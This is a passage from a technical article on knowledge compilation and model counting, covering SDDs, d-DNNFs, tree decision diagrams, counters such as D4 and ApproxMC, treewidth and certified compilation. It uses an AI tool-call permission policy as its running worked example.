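| ¬A ∧ ¬R | Impossible to meet | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The conditions on the left must form a partition, meaning each is satisfiable, no two overlap, and together they cover every setting of A and R, so exactly one condition applies to any call. Each condition and each requirement is itself a smaller SDD for its own branch of the tree. If every left branch holds a single variable x, the only conditions are x and ¬x (or a trivial one that is always true), and the SDD is essentially a BDD.

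Because exactly one condition applies, a program can negate the function by negating each requirement and keeping the conditions unchanged. For the blocked calls, the requirement becomes "impossible" when A holds, E ∧ S when ¬A ∧ R holds, and "none" when ¬A ∧ ¬R holds. The count is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, as expected.

To combine two SDDs with AND, a program pairs every condition of one with every condition of the other, drops the pairs whose conditions contradict each other, and joins the two requirements in each remaining pair with AND. Suppose the operator adds the rule "no unapproved call may send data outside", or A ∨ ¬E. The SDD for this rule has the conditions A, with no requirement, and ¬A, with the requirement ¬E. Three of the six pairs are contradictory and are dropped. In the other three, A still has no requirement, ¬A ∧ ¬R still has one that cannot be met, and the requirement for ¬A ∧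 R becomes (¬E ∨ ¬S) ∧ ¬E, which simplifies to ¬E. These three conditions again form a partition, and the resulting SDD represents the stricter rule, which permits 10 settings.

These steps can leave several conditions with the same requirement. If E and S are on the left of the tree instead, a program might produce the conditions E ∧ S, E ∧ ¬S and ¬E, where the last two both require A ∨ R. Compression merges those two into ¬E ∨ ¬S. For a given variable tree, each function has only one fully compressed SDD without redundant nodes, so a program can test equivalence by comparing these diagrams, as with BDDs.

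However, compression can make an SDD much larger, because merging takes an OR of conditions, and a long series of ORs can produce an exponentially large result, as it can with BDDs. Capelli and colleagues, drawing on a 2015 result by Van den Broeck and Darwiche, report that the compressed AND of two compressed SDDs can be exponentially larger than either. A compressed SDD can also be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the same function. Even fixing one variable can cause such growth, and negation is the only standard transformation that is always efficient. A program therefore cannot count on having SDDs that are unique and also have a size guarantee at each step.

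### The knowledge compilation map

Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen forms by the queries they support, the transformations they allow and their size. The table below gives their results for CNF, BDDs and d-DNNFs, together with later results for SDDs. "Yes" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. For the AND of two BDDs or two SDDs, "Yes" applies only when both inputs use the same variable order (for BDDs) or variable tree (for SDDs). Most of the "No" entries hold only if P ≠ NP.

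| | CNF | BDD | SDD | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entailment of a clause | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalence | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| AND of two functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negation | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Relative size | Not comparable with the others | Largest of the compiled forms | Can be exponentially smaller than a BDD | Can be exponentially smaller than an SDD |

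A CNF formula can be much smaller or much larger than its compiled form. A function that is true when an odd number of its 20 variables are true needs 524,288 clauses in CNF but only 39 decision nodes in a BDD. However, some short CNF formulas have no small equivalent circuit of any of these kinds.

The compiled forms gain operations and lose compactness from right to left. The extra structure that lets a program combine two BDDs or SDDs also prevents some shortcuts that keep a d-DNNF small. A d-DNNF is usually the sensible choice for an operator who compiles one finished rule and wants counts and probabilities. If people keep adding clauses to the rule or joining it with other rules, BDDs and SDDs are more convenient, provided they fit in memory.

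A known result limits how much the AND gates can shrink a decision-DNNF. Any decision-DNNF of size s has an equivalent free BDD of quasipolynomial size, on the order of s^(log s). A free BDD has no such AND gates but may test variables in a different order on each path. Any exponential advantage that decision-DNNFs have over ordinary BDDs must therefore come from this freedom of order. Quasipolynomial growth can still be large, since with base-2 logarithms s^(log s) is about 10³⁰ for s = 1,000.

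The "Unknown" for equivalence of d-DNNFs is less troubling in practice, because Darwiche and Marquis point to a fast randomized test. A program gives each variable a random weight w, gives its negation 1 − w, and runs the weighted counting pass on both circuits. Different totals prove that the functions differ. With the weights used earlier, the original tool-call rule gives 0.7768 and the stricter one gives 0.604, so the two rules are not equivalent. Equal totals could be a coincidence, but doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime makes that very unlikely. With 100 variables and a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance that two different functions agree is below 1 in 10¹⁶. An auditor who must be certain that two circuits are equivalent would still need another method.

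### Can a program negate a d-DNNF?

A program that can negate and combine with AND can build every other combination, including OR. Negation is therefore central to the knowledge compilation map, but it has proved difficult for d-DNNFs.

Negating a d-DNNF circuit with De Morgan's laws fails at OR gates. The negation of f ∨ g is ¬f ∧ ¬g, and this new AND gate is usually not decomposable because f and g usually share variables. Darwiche and Marquis give a method for negating deterministic circuits, but it does not preserve decomposability.

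Decision-DNNFs avoid this problem because they can be negated gate by gate with two rules. The negation of "if x then f, else g" is "if x then ¬f, else ¬g". The negation of f ∧ g is ¬f ∨ (f ∧ ¬g), which is deterministic, and decomposable as long as f and g share no variables. The result is a d-DNNF that is larger than the original by at most a constant factor, though it may no longer be a decision-DNNF. The negated tool-call rule is ¬A ∧ (¬R ∨ (R ∧ E ∧ S)), which has 4 + 1 = 5 satisfying settings.

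Whether structured d-DNNFs can always be negated with only polynomial growth in size was an open question from 2008 until Vinall-Smeeth (2024) proved, in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*, that they cannot. For every n, there is a function that has a structured d-DNNF of size n but whose negation needs size roughly n^(log n), even if the circuit for the negation need not be deterministic. The proof does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

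The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to compute a function when each sees only part of the input. When the variables are divided into two groups, a rectangle is a set of assignments formed by combining every member of some set of assignments to one group with every member of some set of assignments to the other. With A and R in one group and E and S in the other, the permitted tool calls split into two rectangles: approved calls with any E and S, and unapproved reversible calls in which E and S are not both true. For any structured d-DNNF of size s, the variables can be divided, with at least a third of them on each side, so that the satisfying assignments split into at most s rectangles that don't overlap. A small circuit for the negation would likewise cover the remaining assignments with few rectangles, though these might overlap.

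Vinall-Smeeth started from functions in earlier work for which about 2ᵏ rectangles are enough for the satisfying assignments but about 2^(k²) are necessary for the rest. Ignoring smaller factors, k = 20 gives about a million rectangles for the satisfying assignments and 10¹²⁰ for the rest. The earlier result covered only one division of the variables, but a circuit's designer can choose any variable tree. Vinall-Smeeth therefore adapted a construction that adds inputs for rearranging the variables, so that the function stays hard however the designer divides them.

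The theorem also separates structured d-DNNFs from SDDs. If the hard function had a small SDD, a program could quickly negate it to get a small structured circuit for the function's negation, which the theorem rules out. *On the relation between structured d-DNNFs and SDDs* (2019) had already given a partial converse. If a function and its negation both have small structured d-DNNFs for the same variable tree, the function has a small SDD, provided the SDD may use auxiliary variables.

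For general d-DNNFs, the question about negation that Darwiche and Marquis marked as unknown in 2002 still appears to be open in late 2026. The 2024 proof does not apply to them because its rectangle argument relies on a single division of the variables, and a general d-DNNF can divide its variables differently in different places. Without determinism, the answer is no. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) gives short formulas, each an OR of two-literal ANDs, whose negations need DNNFs of exponential size.

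### Newer forms

Some recent forms relax the conditions on the gates. Weak DNNF, for example, lets the inputs of an AND gate share variables in a restricted way. Illner and Kučera place it on the knowledge compilation map in *A Compiler for Weak Decomposable Negation Normal Form*. It supports the same queries and transformations as DNNF, so it doesn't offer fast counting either.

*d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) extends the method to formulas whose basic statements are related by their meaning, such as inequalities between numbers. A payment rule might use the predicates "amount above 100" and "amount above 500". An ordinary d-DNNF treats these as unrelated variables, so it would count the impossible setting in which only the second is true.

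Capelli and colleagues introduced tree decision diagrams in April 2026 to keep the convenience of BDDs while following a variable tree. Each node of the tree has its own set of diagram nodes, no two of which are ever true together. A pair of diagram nodes, one from the left branch and one from the right, may feed at most one diagram node above. For the odd-or-even function, two diagram nodes per tree node are enough, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The pairing rule is easy to check, unlike determinism in a general DNNF.

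Tree decision diagrams support the same standard queries and transformations as BDDs. For a given variable tree, each function has exactly one smallest diagram, which can be found in polynomial time. Combining two of these smallest diagrams and minimizing the result is also efficient, which is not guaranteed for compressed SDDs. However, tree decision diagrams can be much larger than SDDs. Capelli and colleagues show this with a function that counts how many of its n inputs are true and returns the input at that position. It has an SDD of size proportional to n³, but every tree decision diagram for it is exponentially large. In the other direction, every tree decision diagram has an equivalent SDD of at most about the square of its size, though the SDD may need a different variable tree.

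Capelli and colleagues left open how much smaller tree decision diagrams can be than BDDs. In *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*, Berkholz and Micun (2026) showed in September that the gap is at most quasipolynomial. To prove this, they stack the BDD for one branch of the tree on copies of the BDD for the other, always copying the one for the branch with fewer variables to limit the growth. They also showed that a program can test two tree decision diagrams for equivalence in polynomial time even if they follow different variable trees. Nobody knows whether this is possible for SDDs and structured d-DNNFs. *Factor Rank* (2026) has since proposed an algebraic generalization of tree decision diagrams. TiDiDi, a program built on tree decision diagrams, did well in the 2026 Model Counting Competition for a solver that combines clauses one after another.

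## How compilers and model counters work

Most programs that build decision-DNNFs are modified satisfiability solvers. They are based on DPLL, a search procedure from 1962 that picks a variable, gives it a value, simplifies the clauses and continues until it has satisfied every clause or reached a contradiction. A satisfiability solver stops the first time it satisfies every clause, but a model counter has to try both values of every variable it picks and add up the results. Without shortcuts, this would take about as long as checking every combination of values, so a counter's speed depends on how much of the search it can skip.

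### One search, step by step

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *gDMC*, set out the procedure that most current counters share. Given a CNF formula, the program does the following:

1. Propagate. If a clause has only one literal (a variable or its negation) left, that literal must be true. The program sets it, simplifies the other clauses and repeats. If a clause runs out of literals, the count is 0.
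2. Look up. If the cache already holds a count for the simplified formula, the program returns it.
3. Split. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, called components, the program counts each component separately and multiplies the results.
4. Branch. Otherwise, the program picks a variable, counts once with it true and once with it false, adds the two counts and stores the sum in the cache.

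Some variables drop out of the clauses without ever getting a value. Each of these doubles the count.

A longer version of the tool-call policy shows all four steps. It has three new variables: T (the receiving address is on a trusted list), L (the system logs the call) and B (the call runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment). The policy has four clauses:

- A ∨ R: an unapproved call must be reversible
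- A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S: an unapproved call must not send sensitive data outside
- ¬A ∨ T ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S: an approved call may send sensitive data outside only to a trusted address
- A ∨ L ∨ B: an unapproved call needs a log entry or a sandbox

Suppose the program branches on A and tries false first. Propagation sets R to true, and the third clause disappears because it contains ¬A. The remaining clauses, ¬E ∨ ¬S and L ∨ B, share no variables. Each has 3 satisfying assignments, which the program finds by branching once more, and it caches both counts. With A true, only T ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S remains, so the program branches on T. If T is true, no clauses remain. If T is false, ¬E ∨ ¬S remains, and its count is already in the cache.

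| Branch | What remains | Free variables | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false (R true) | ¬E ∨ ¬S and L ∨ B | T | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| A true, T true | Nothing | R, E, S, L, B | 32 |
| A true, T false | ¬E ∨ ¬S, from the cache | R, L, B | 3 × 8 = 24 |

The policy permits 18 + 32 + 24 = 74 of the 128 settings.

### The record of the search is the circuit

To turn this counter into a compiler, a programmer only has to make it write down what it does. Each branch becomes an "if x then f, else g" gate, each split becomes an AND gate, and each cache hit becomes a second connection to a part that already exists. For the four-clause policy, the record is

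permit = (¬A ∧ R ∧ K ∧ (L ∨ (¬L ∧ B))) ∨ (A ∧ (T ∨ (¬T ∧ K)))

where K stands for ¬E ∨ (E ∧ ¬S), which the circuit stores only once. This is a decision-DNNF, because the program splits only when the parts share no variables and every OR gate comes from a branch.

*The Language of Search* (Huang and Darwiche 2011, first appeared in 2007) proved that this works in general and that each style of search produces its own compiled form. Search that branches but never splits produces free BDDs, which may test variables in a different order on each path. With one fixed variable order, it produces ordinary BDDs. Search that both branches and splits produces decision-DNNFs.

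The correspondence also limits how fast model counters can be. If a formula has no small decision-DNNF, no counter of this kind can be fast on it, however it chooses its variables, because a fast run would produce a small decision-DNNF. The limit still applies to modern tools, since Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026) show that decision-DNNFs with added annotations closely match what state-of-the-art counters do.

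### Learned clauses

Modern solvers also learn from contradictions. Suppose a policy requires that external calls use encryption (¬E ∨ X), that encryption uses a stored key (¬X ∨ Y) and that external calls never use a stored key (¬E ∨ ¬Y). Setting E to true forces X, which forces Y, but the third clause forces ¬Y. The solver traces this contradiction back to E and adds the clause ¬E, so it never sets E to true again. The new clause follows from the old ones, so adding it doesn't change the model count.

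A learned clause can still corrupt the cache. Suppose that in some branch the formula has split into c ∨ d and a second component that is contradictory, but the program hasn't yet detected the contradiction. No assignment satisfies this branch, so any statement about it follows logically, including a learned clause that makes c true here. If the program applies that clause while counting c ∨ d, it gets 2 instead of 3. The branch's total is still correct, because the contradictory component has a count of 0 and the product is 0. But the cache now holds a wrong count for c ∨ d, and another branch may use it.

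Xu and colleagues prove that this error can occur only when some component in the branch is unsatisfiable. If the other components are all satisfiable, any assignment that satisfies c ∨ d extends to one that satisfies the whole branch. A learned clause about c and d alone therefore follows from c ∨ d, so it cannot remove any assignment that satisfies c ∨ d. D4, a compiler and counter that Jean-Marie Lagniez and Pierre Marquis introduced in 2017, avoids the error by checking satisfiability at every branch. Most other counters skip this check to save time and instead delete suspect cache entries when they find a contradiction. Such details are easy to get wrong, which is one reason to have a counter produce a certificate.

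### Building from the bottom up

Bottom-up compilation combines small BDDs or SDDs, either clause by clause or, for a circuit, gate by gate, so it does not need CNF.

Huang and Darwiche point out that top-down search builds only the final diagram, so it avoids the oversized intermediate diagrams that a long series of such steps can produce. The search can still take more work than one would expect from the final diagram's size, because it explores dead ends that leave nothing in the diagram. It also solves some problems twice, because the cache normally matches two formulas only when their clauses are identical.

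Bottom-up methods can become slow after many edits, even when the rules change by only one clause at a time. In *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse*, Bartal, Fried and Lagniez (2026) tested PBCount2, a counter that keeps a decision diagram for each constraint and merges the diagrams again after every change. They acknowledge that PBCount2 may be faster than their own search-based tool over the first five changes. But when they removed clauses one at a time, PBCount2 ran out of time on almost all the formulas, including some that D4 could count in under a second.

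### Treewidth

Treewidth, which measures how interconnected the clauses are, is a better guide to compilation time than the number of variables, which is a poor one. It is defined using a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that occur together in a clause. Overlapping groups of variables, called bags, cover this graph and are arranged in a tree. The two variables joined by any line must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

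The four-clause policy needs three bags: {A, R}, {A, E, S, T} and {A, L, B}. The largest has four variables, and no arrangement can make it smaller because one clause contains all four, so the treewidth is 3. The bags share only A, so they are independent once A has a value. A program can therefore work through the 4 + 16 + 8 = 28 settings of the separate bags instead of the 128 settings of all seven variables.

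A program can count the models of a formula with n variables and treewidth k in time proportional to 2ᵏ · n, as Bartal and colleagues note. Recording the program's steps gives a d-DNNF whose size has the same kind of bound. A formula with 10,000 variables and treewidth 20 takes about 10 billion steps, which one computer can easily run. If every pair of 60 variables shares a clause, the treewidth is 59 and the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 1,100 years at a billion steps a second. BDDs have a weaker guarantee because their variable order is fixed. Huang and Darwiche cite a bound for them that is exponential in the cutwidth, the largest number of clauses that straddle any one point when the variables are arranged in a line.

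These are upper bounds, so a formula with high treewidth may still be easy to count. A single clause with 60 variables has treewidth 59, yet exactly one setting violates it, so the count is 2⁶⁰ − 1. Even so, treewidth predicts performance fairly well. *Model Counting in the Wild* (Shaw, 2024) found that the speed of compilation-based counters correlates with it.

Real formulas often have a treewidth too high for the bound to be useful, but counters still use the tree to guide branching. SharpSAT-TD, which Tuukka Korhonen and Matti Järvisalo introduced in 2021, prioritizes variables from bags near the top of the tree, since setting these tends to break the formula into components early. This suggests writing policies in separate parts that share only a few variables, such as "a person approved the call". A policy with hundreds of such parts may compile more easily than a much shorter one that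 relates every condition to every other.

### Turning circuits into CNF

Top-down compilers take CNF as input, but rules and classifiers rarely come in that form, and converting them by multiplying out the brackets can make them exponentially larger. For example, the alarm from the section on BDDs, (u₁ ∧ f₁) ∨ … ∨ (uₙ ∧ fₙ), goes off if an agent has used any forbidden tool. Multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ clauses, which is more than a billion for 30 tools.

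The usual remedy is to name the intermediate results. For each tool, a new variable gᵢ stands for uᵢ ∧ fᵢ, and three clauses tie it to its meaning:

- ¬gᵢ ∨ uᵢ
- ¬gᵢ ∨ fᵢ
- gᵢ ∨ ¬uᵢ ∨ ¬fᵢ

A final clause, g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, completes the formula, which has 91 clauses for 30 tools. The extra variables don't affect the count, because the original variables determine the value of every gᵢ.

Some encodings save space by leaving out the third clause for each tool. This doesn't affect satisfiability, because the remaining clauses still ensure that gᵢ is true only when tool i is both used and forbidden, but it can make the model count too high. With two tools, the alarm goes off in 7 of 16 settings, so the correct count is 7. Without the third clauses, gᵢ may be false even when tool i is both used and forbidden. In the setting where both tools are used and forbidden, three assignments to g₁ and g₂ then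 satisfy the formula instead of one, and the count rises to 9.

Projected model counting gives the right answer for either encoding. The user names the variables that matter, and the program counts the settings of those variables that extend to at least one satisfying assignment. In the example, projecting onto the u and f variables gives 7 again. Some questions need projection whatever the encoding, such as how many combinations of E and S the original tool-call rule can ever permit. The rule permits 11 settings of all four variables, but the projected count is 4, because the rule permits every combination of E and S when there is approval.

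Projection makes counting harder in theory. Fichte and Hecher place it in a higher complexity class than ordinary counting, because deciding whether to count a single setting means solving a satisfiability problem. Projection also restricts the search, because a program normally has to branch on the chosen variables first to avoid counting the same setting twice, even if another order would split the formula sooner.

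Translation to CNF can also hide structure that a specialized counter could use. *An Exhaustive DPLL Approach to Model Counting over Integer Linear Constraints* (2025) compared a counter that works directly on linear inequalities with SharpSAT-TD running on CNF translations. On random problems, the direct counter solved more than 1,500 instances with 78 seconds for each. SharpSAT-TD solved fewer with an hour for each, even when a preprocessor simplified its input. But SharpSAT-TD also solved 65 instances that the direct counter did not, so it would be sensible to try both on a policy with many numerical thresholds.

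### What current tools achieve

The main public test of these programs is the yearly Model Counting Competition. Ganak won in 2024 and 2025. Its 2025 version solved 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past competitions within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier approach. D4, which also outputs the compiled circuit, solved 123 of 180 competition formulas within 4,000 seconds, according to figures quoted in *count-catcher* (2026). The organizers look for formulas that challenge the best solvers, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on an ordinary permission policy, which may be much easier.

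Some exact counters are correct only with high probability. Ganak, for example, saves memory by caching a short hash of each component instead of the component itself, so the count could be wrong if two different components have the same hash. The risk seems small in practice, as *GANAK* (Sharma, 2019) reports correct counts on every benchmark tested.

Arithmetic is another source of error. Double-precision numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, and a formula with 100 variables can easily have more satisfying assignments than that. In Fichte and Hecher's overview of solvers up to 2023, SharpSAT-TD and the older compiler C2D used arithmetic of unlimited precision, while D4 and Ganak could lose a little precision. Rounding can hide the difference between two versions of a policy that differ on only a handful of settings, so the solver's precision is worth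 checking first when comparing them.

### Spreading the work over many machines

Counting is harder to split across machines than satisfiability solving. A satisfiability search can stop as soon as one machine finds a solution, but a count is complete only when the slowest machine finishes.

*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* presents dkc, the first distributed compiler for decision-DNNFs. A master program divides the problem into cases that each fix a few variables, such as "A true and T false", and worker programs compile the cases with D4. No two cases overlap and together they cover every assignment, so a single OR gate over all the workers' circuits gives a valid d-DNNF for the whole formula. The circuits stay in the workers' memory, and the master answers a counting query by adding up the workers' counts, so the full circuit can be too large for any one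 machine.

*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* tested dkc on formulas from the 2025 competition with 900 seconds and 32 GiB of memory per run:

| Program | Formulas compiled |
|---|---|
| D4 on its own | 76 |
| dkc, 1 worker | 69 |
| dkc, 2 workers | 83 |
| dkc, 8 workers | 96 |
| dkc, 127 workers | 113 |

With 127 workers, dkc compiled about 50% more formulas than plain D4. The gain is modest for so much hardware, as we would expect when difficulty grows exponentially. On some formulas dkc was slower than D4, probably because dividing the problem in advance interfered with a good variable order. Simple queries were also often slower on the distributed circuit, because sending messages between machines took longer than the calculation.

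Xu and colleagues' gDMC, which counts but does not compile, divides the work as it runs. When a worker runs out of work, it takes over an unexplored branch from a busy one. This is practical for counting because workers exchange only short task descriptions and numbers, whereas a compiler's workers would have to exchange pieces of circuit. With 128 cores and 900 seconds, three earlier distributed counters solved 35, 104 and 108 recent competition formulas, and gDMC solved more than any of them. gDMC also checks that every component is satisfiable before sharing it, which rules out the cache error described above.

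### Reusing work when a policy changes

Most counters start over each time operators edit their policies. Bartal and colleagues built d4-dyn, a version of D4 that keeps its cache from one formula to the next.

Leaving the old cache in place would give wrong answers. To save memory, D4 and SharpSAT omit two-literal clauses from the label they store a component under, which is safe while the formula stays the same. But x ∨ y and (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) would then get the same label, although the first has 3 satisfying assignments and the second has 2. d4-dyn therefore stores every clause in full, which uses considerably more memory. It also rewrites each component in a standard form, so it can often recognize components that differ only in their variable names. In the four-clause policy, ¬E ∨ ¬S and L ∨ B are the same in this sense, since flipping and renaming the variables turns one into the other.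 With weighted counting, this works only if the weights match too.

The main test used 264 networks of arguments that attack one another, each with a sequence of 1,000 random revisions. With a limit of one hour per sequence, d4-dyn finished 203, D4 167 and Ganak 148. The cache accounts for only part of this lead, since d4-dyn still finished 187 with sharing switched off. The rest comes from a different rule for choosing variables and from not having to restart for every formula. On one sequence where sharing clearly helped, d4-dyn found 766 reusable stored results, while the version without sharing found none and ran out of time after 921 formulas.

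The benefit shrinks as the formulas get harder, partly because the full labels take up memory. For hard formulas that change only by losing clauses, computing the tree of bags once and reusing it often helped more. The old tree stays valid because removing a clause never adds a line to the graph.

### Approximate counting by hashing

When exact counting takes too long, a program can estimate the count with a satisfiability solver and random exclusive-OR (XOR) constraints. To build each constraint, the program includes each variable with probability one half, then requires the number of included variables that are true to be either even or odd, chosen with equal probability. Any given assignment meets such a constraint with probability one half, so each constraint removes about half of the satisfying assignments. The program adds constraints until few enough assignments remain for the solver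 to list, then multiplies the number remaining by two for each constraint added. If 11 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 11 × 2²⁰, or about 11.5 million.

*Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), which uses the technique for optimization, traces it to Leslie Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution. Even one yes-or-no answer from the solver gives information about the number of solutions. With 30 constraints added, the formula probably remains satisfiable if it originally had more than 2³² solutions and probably becomes unsatisfiable if it had fewer than 2²⁸.

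The standard guarantee has two parameters that the user chooses, ε for the error and δ for the risk. If N is the true count, then with probability at least 1 − δ

N / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) · N

ApproxMC, the best-known program of this kind, ran with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 in the experiments of *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026). With these settings, if the true count is one million, the estimate lies between about 952,000 and 1,050,000 at least 90% of the time.

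The guarantee holds for every formula because the randomness comes from the constraints, not the formula. For any two different assignments, the chance that both meet a constraint is exactly one quarter, as if they were independent. The variance of the number of surviving assignments is therefore no larger than its mean. If the mean is 1,600, then by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that the number is off by 5% or more is at most 1 / (0.05² × 1,600), or 25%. To reduce this risk, the program repeats the procedure with fresh constraints and takes the median. The median of nine runs is off by that much only if at least five of the runs are, which happens less than 5% of the time. Estimates based on ordinary sampling or simplified probability models can be faster, but they have only a one-sided guarantee or none.

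Approximation considerably extends the range of problems that counters can solve. *CSB* (2026) describes a counter for formulas about fixed-length binary numbers. Its exact mode finished 418 of 661 instances, and its approximate mode finished 640. Shaw found that ApproxMC solved 1,041 of 1,182 projected instances, more than any other counter in the comparison. By using the most suitable counter for each instance, Shaw could solve 2,106 of 2,262. Researchers have also applied approximate counting to neural networks.

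ApproxMC, the approximate method, first checks whether the formula has only a few satisfying assignments. If so, it lists them and returns the exact count. This is useful for audits where violations are rare, because an answer of "no violations" is as reliable as the satisfiability solver that ApproxMC uses. The main disadvantage is that ApproxMC produces no compiled form, so every new question requires another run.

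## Certificates that an outsider can check

If a satisfiability solver finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it by putting the values into the formula. A model counter usually returns only a number, so someone told that the tool-call rule permits 11 settings can't tell from that answer whether the correct count is 11 or 10. Mistakes in counts can go unnoticed for years. *count-catcher*, a paper that Johannes Fichte and Stefan Szeider posted in October 2026, gives several examples, including an incorrect 1939 count of 7 × 7 Latin squares that stood until 1948. Running a second counter helps, but two programs that use the same method can make the same mistake.

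An auditor who has the compiled circuit as well as the count can redo the count in one pass over the circuit, but the circuit may not represent the same function as the formula. *Certifying Top-Down Decision-DNNF Compilers* (Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis, 2021) points out that deciding whether a CNF formula and a decision-DNNF are equivalent is coNP-complete. The constant-0 circuit is correct exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast test for correct circuits would also decide unsatisfiability quickly.

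The compiler, or a helper program, can write a certificate, which is a file containing enough of the reasoning for a much simpler program, the checker, to confirm the result. The auditor then needs to trust the checker but not the compiler.

### What a certificate has to prove

A certificate for a count has to establish three facts:

- Forward implication: every setting that satisfies the formula also satisfies the circuit. Otherwise the circuit misses some settings.
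- Reverse implication: every setting that satisfies the circuit also satisfies the formula. Otherwise the circuit includes settings that it should not.
- Validity: the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. Otherwise the count can be wrong even if the circuit represents the right function.

The certificate must also fix the list of variables, because adding a variable that appears in no clause doubles the count.

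The reverse implication, that the DNNF implies the formula, is easier to check because a checker can quickly test whether the DNNF implies each of the formula's clauses. Checking the forward implication, that the formula implies the DNNF, can be as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable, so the checker needs more information from the certificate.

### A certificate for the tool-call rule

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, describe a certificate format called CPOG. The tool-call rule is short enough to show a whole certificate. Its CNF version has two clauses:

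- Clause 1: A ∨ R
- Clause 2: A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S

The certificate first declares the nodes of the circuit from the bottom up and gives each node its own variable.

| Node | Definition | Why the gate is valid | Share of settings that make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | E ∧ ¬S | No shared variables | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| N2 | ¬E ∨ N1 | N1 requires E | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |
| N3 | ¬A ∧ R ∧ N2 | No shared variables | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
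| N4 (root) | A ∨ N3 | N3 requires ¬A | 1/2 + 3/16 = 11/16 |

Each declaration also adds clauses that define the new variable, as in the CNF translation of the forbidden-tool alarm. The four declarations add 13 clauses in total.

The proofs all use one rule, reverse unit propagation. To confirm that a clause follows from earlier ones, the checker assumes the clause is false and works through a list of earlier clauses. Each clause on the list must force the value of one more variable, until the last one produces a contradiction. The certificate supplies the list, so the checker never has to search.

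The forward proof has to show that the root, N4, is true whenever both clauses of the rule are. The checker assumes that N4 is false and reasons as follows:

1. N4 is false, so A and N3 are both false.
2. A is false, so clause 1 makes R true.
3. N3 is false although ¬A and R are true, so N2 is false.
4. N2 is false, so E is true and N1 is false.
5. N1 is false although E is true, so S is true.
6. A is false and E and S are true, which contradicts clause 2.

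This rule needs only one such argument. Larger formulas need many intermediate clauses, and the program that generates the certificate may have to call a satisfiability solver to find them.

The reverse proof deletes the rule's clauses one at a time, after showing that each follows from what remains. For clause 1, the checker assumes that A and R are false. N3 requires R, so N3 is false, which makes N4 false and contradicts the forward proof's conclusion that N4 is true. For clause 2, the checker assumes that A is false and that E and S are true. This makes N1 false, then N2, N3 and N4, which contradicts the same conclusion. After both deletions, only the definitions of the nodes and the statement that N4 is true remain, so the circuit is equivalent to the rule.

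Finally, the checker computes the count from the shares in the last column of the table. The root's share is 11/16, and multiplying it by the 16 possible settings gives a count of 11.

### Certified compilers in practice

Capelli and colleagues had earlier built CD4, a version of the compiler D4 that annotates each gate in its circuit with the branch of the search that first created it. The checker uses this annotation to work out which simplified formula the gate represents, and confirms that the formula is the same wherever the circuit reuses the gate. A separate program, DRAT-trim, checks the learned clauses. D4 compiled 584 of 703 test formulas. CD4 compiled 580, and 469 of its circuits passed the full check. DRAT-trim crashed on 69 of the others, and checking ran out of time on the remaining 42. At the median, the certificate roughly doubled the size of the output.

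Bryant and colleagues later found that this check could accept a wrong circuit. DRAT-trim allows a new clause if adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, but such a clause can still change the number of satisfying settings. Suppose the rule is A ∨ R, and a third variable, L, records whether the system logs the call. The rule permits 6 of the 8 settings. DRAT-trim would accept the extra clause L ∨ ¬R, because any setting that violates it can be fixed by making L true, but the count would fall to 4. Allowing only reverse unit propagation prevents this.

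An early version of CPOG had a similar gap. It let proofs that two inputs of an OR gate exclude each other use the formula's own clauses as well as the definitions of nodes. CPOG now allows only the definitions. Bryant and colleagues discovered that the looser rule could be exploited when they tried to prove their checker correct in the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

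Certificates take considerable time to produce. Of the 123 competition formulas that D4 compiled within 4,000 seconds, Bryant and colleagues fully certified 111. Generating and checking the certificate took a median of 12.5 times as long as compiling. CD4 was usually faster, but it depends on D4's internal workings and cannot certify a run in which D4 first simplifies the formula. CPOG can cover the simplification and compilation together.

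For seven more formulas, they could prove only the reverse implication. This can still be useful, for example when the formula describes violations of a rule, because it shows that every violation in the circuit is real, though the circuit may omit others.

An outside auditor has reason to want a certificate even if the compiler is reliable, because a company could change the circuit or the count before handing it over. Certificates may seem unnecessary to an operator that compiles its own rules, since Bryant and colleagues never saw D4 produce a wrong result in thousands of runs.

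Some systems check a circuit internally before using it. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a system that combines neural networks with logical rules on graphics processors. After compiling a formula into a circuit, the system tries to prove that every setting that satisfies the formula also satisfies the circuit, and vice versa. If either proof fails, it rejects the circuit. The proofs do not cover the earlier steps that turn a program into a formula, or validity, which depends on how the compiler builds the circuit. On a small arithmetic task, the first compilation and check took about a minute, most of it spent proving equivalence. XLOG reuses the circuit while the neural network trains, so it compiles and checks it only once.

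### Turning a count into a theorem

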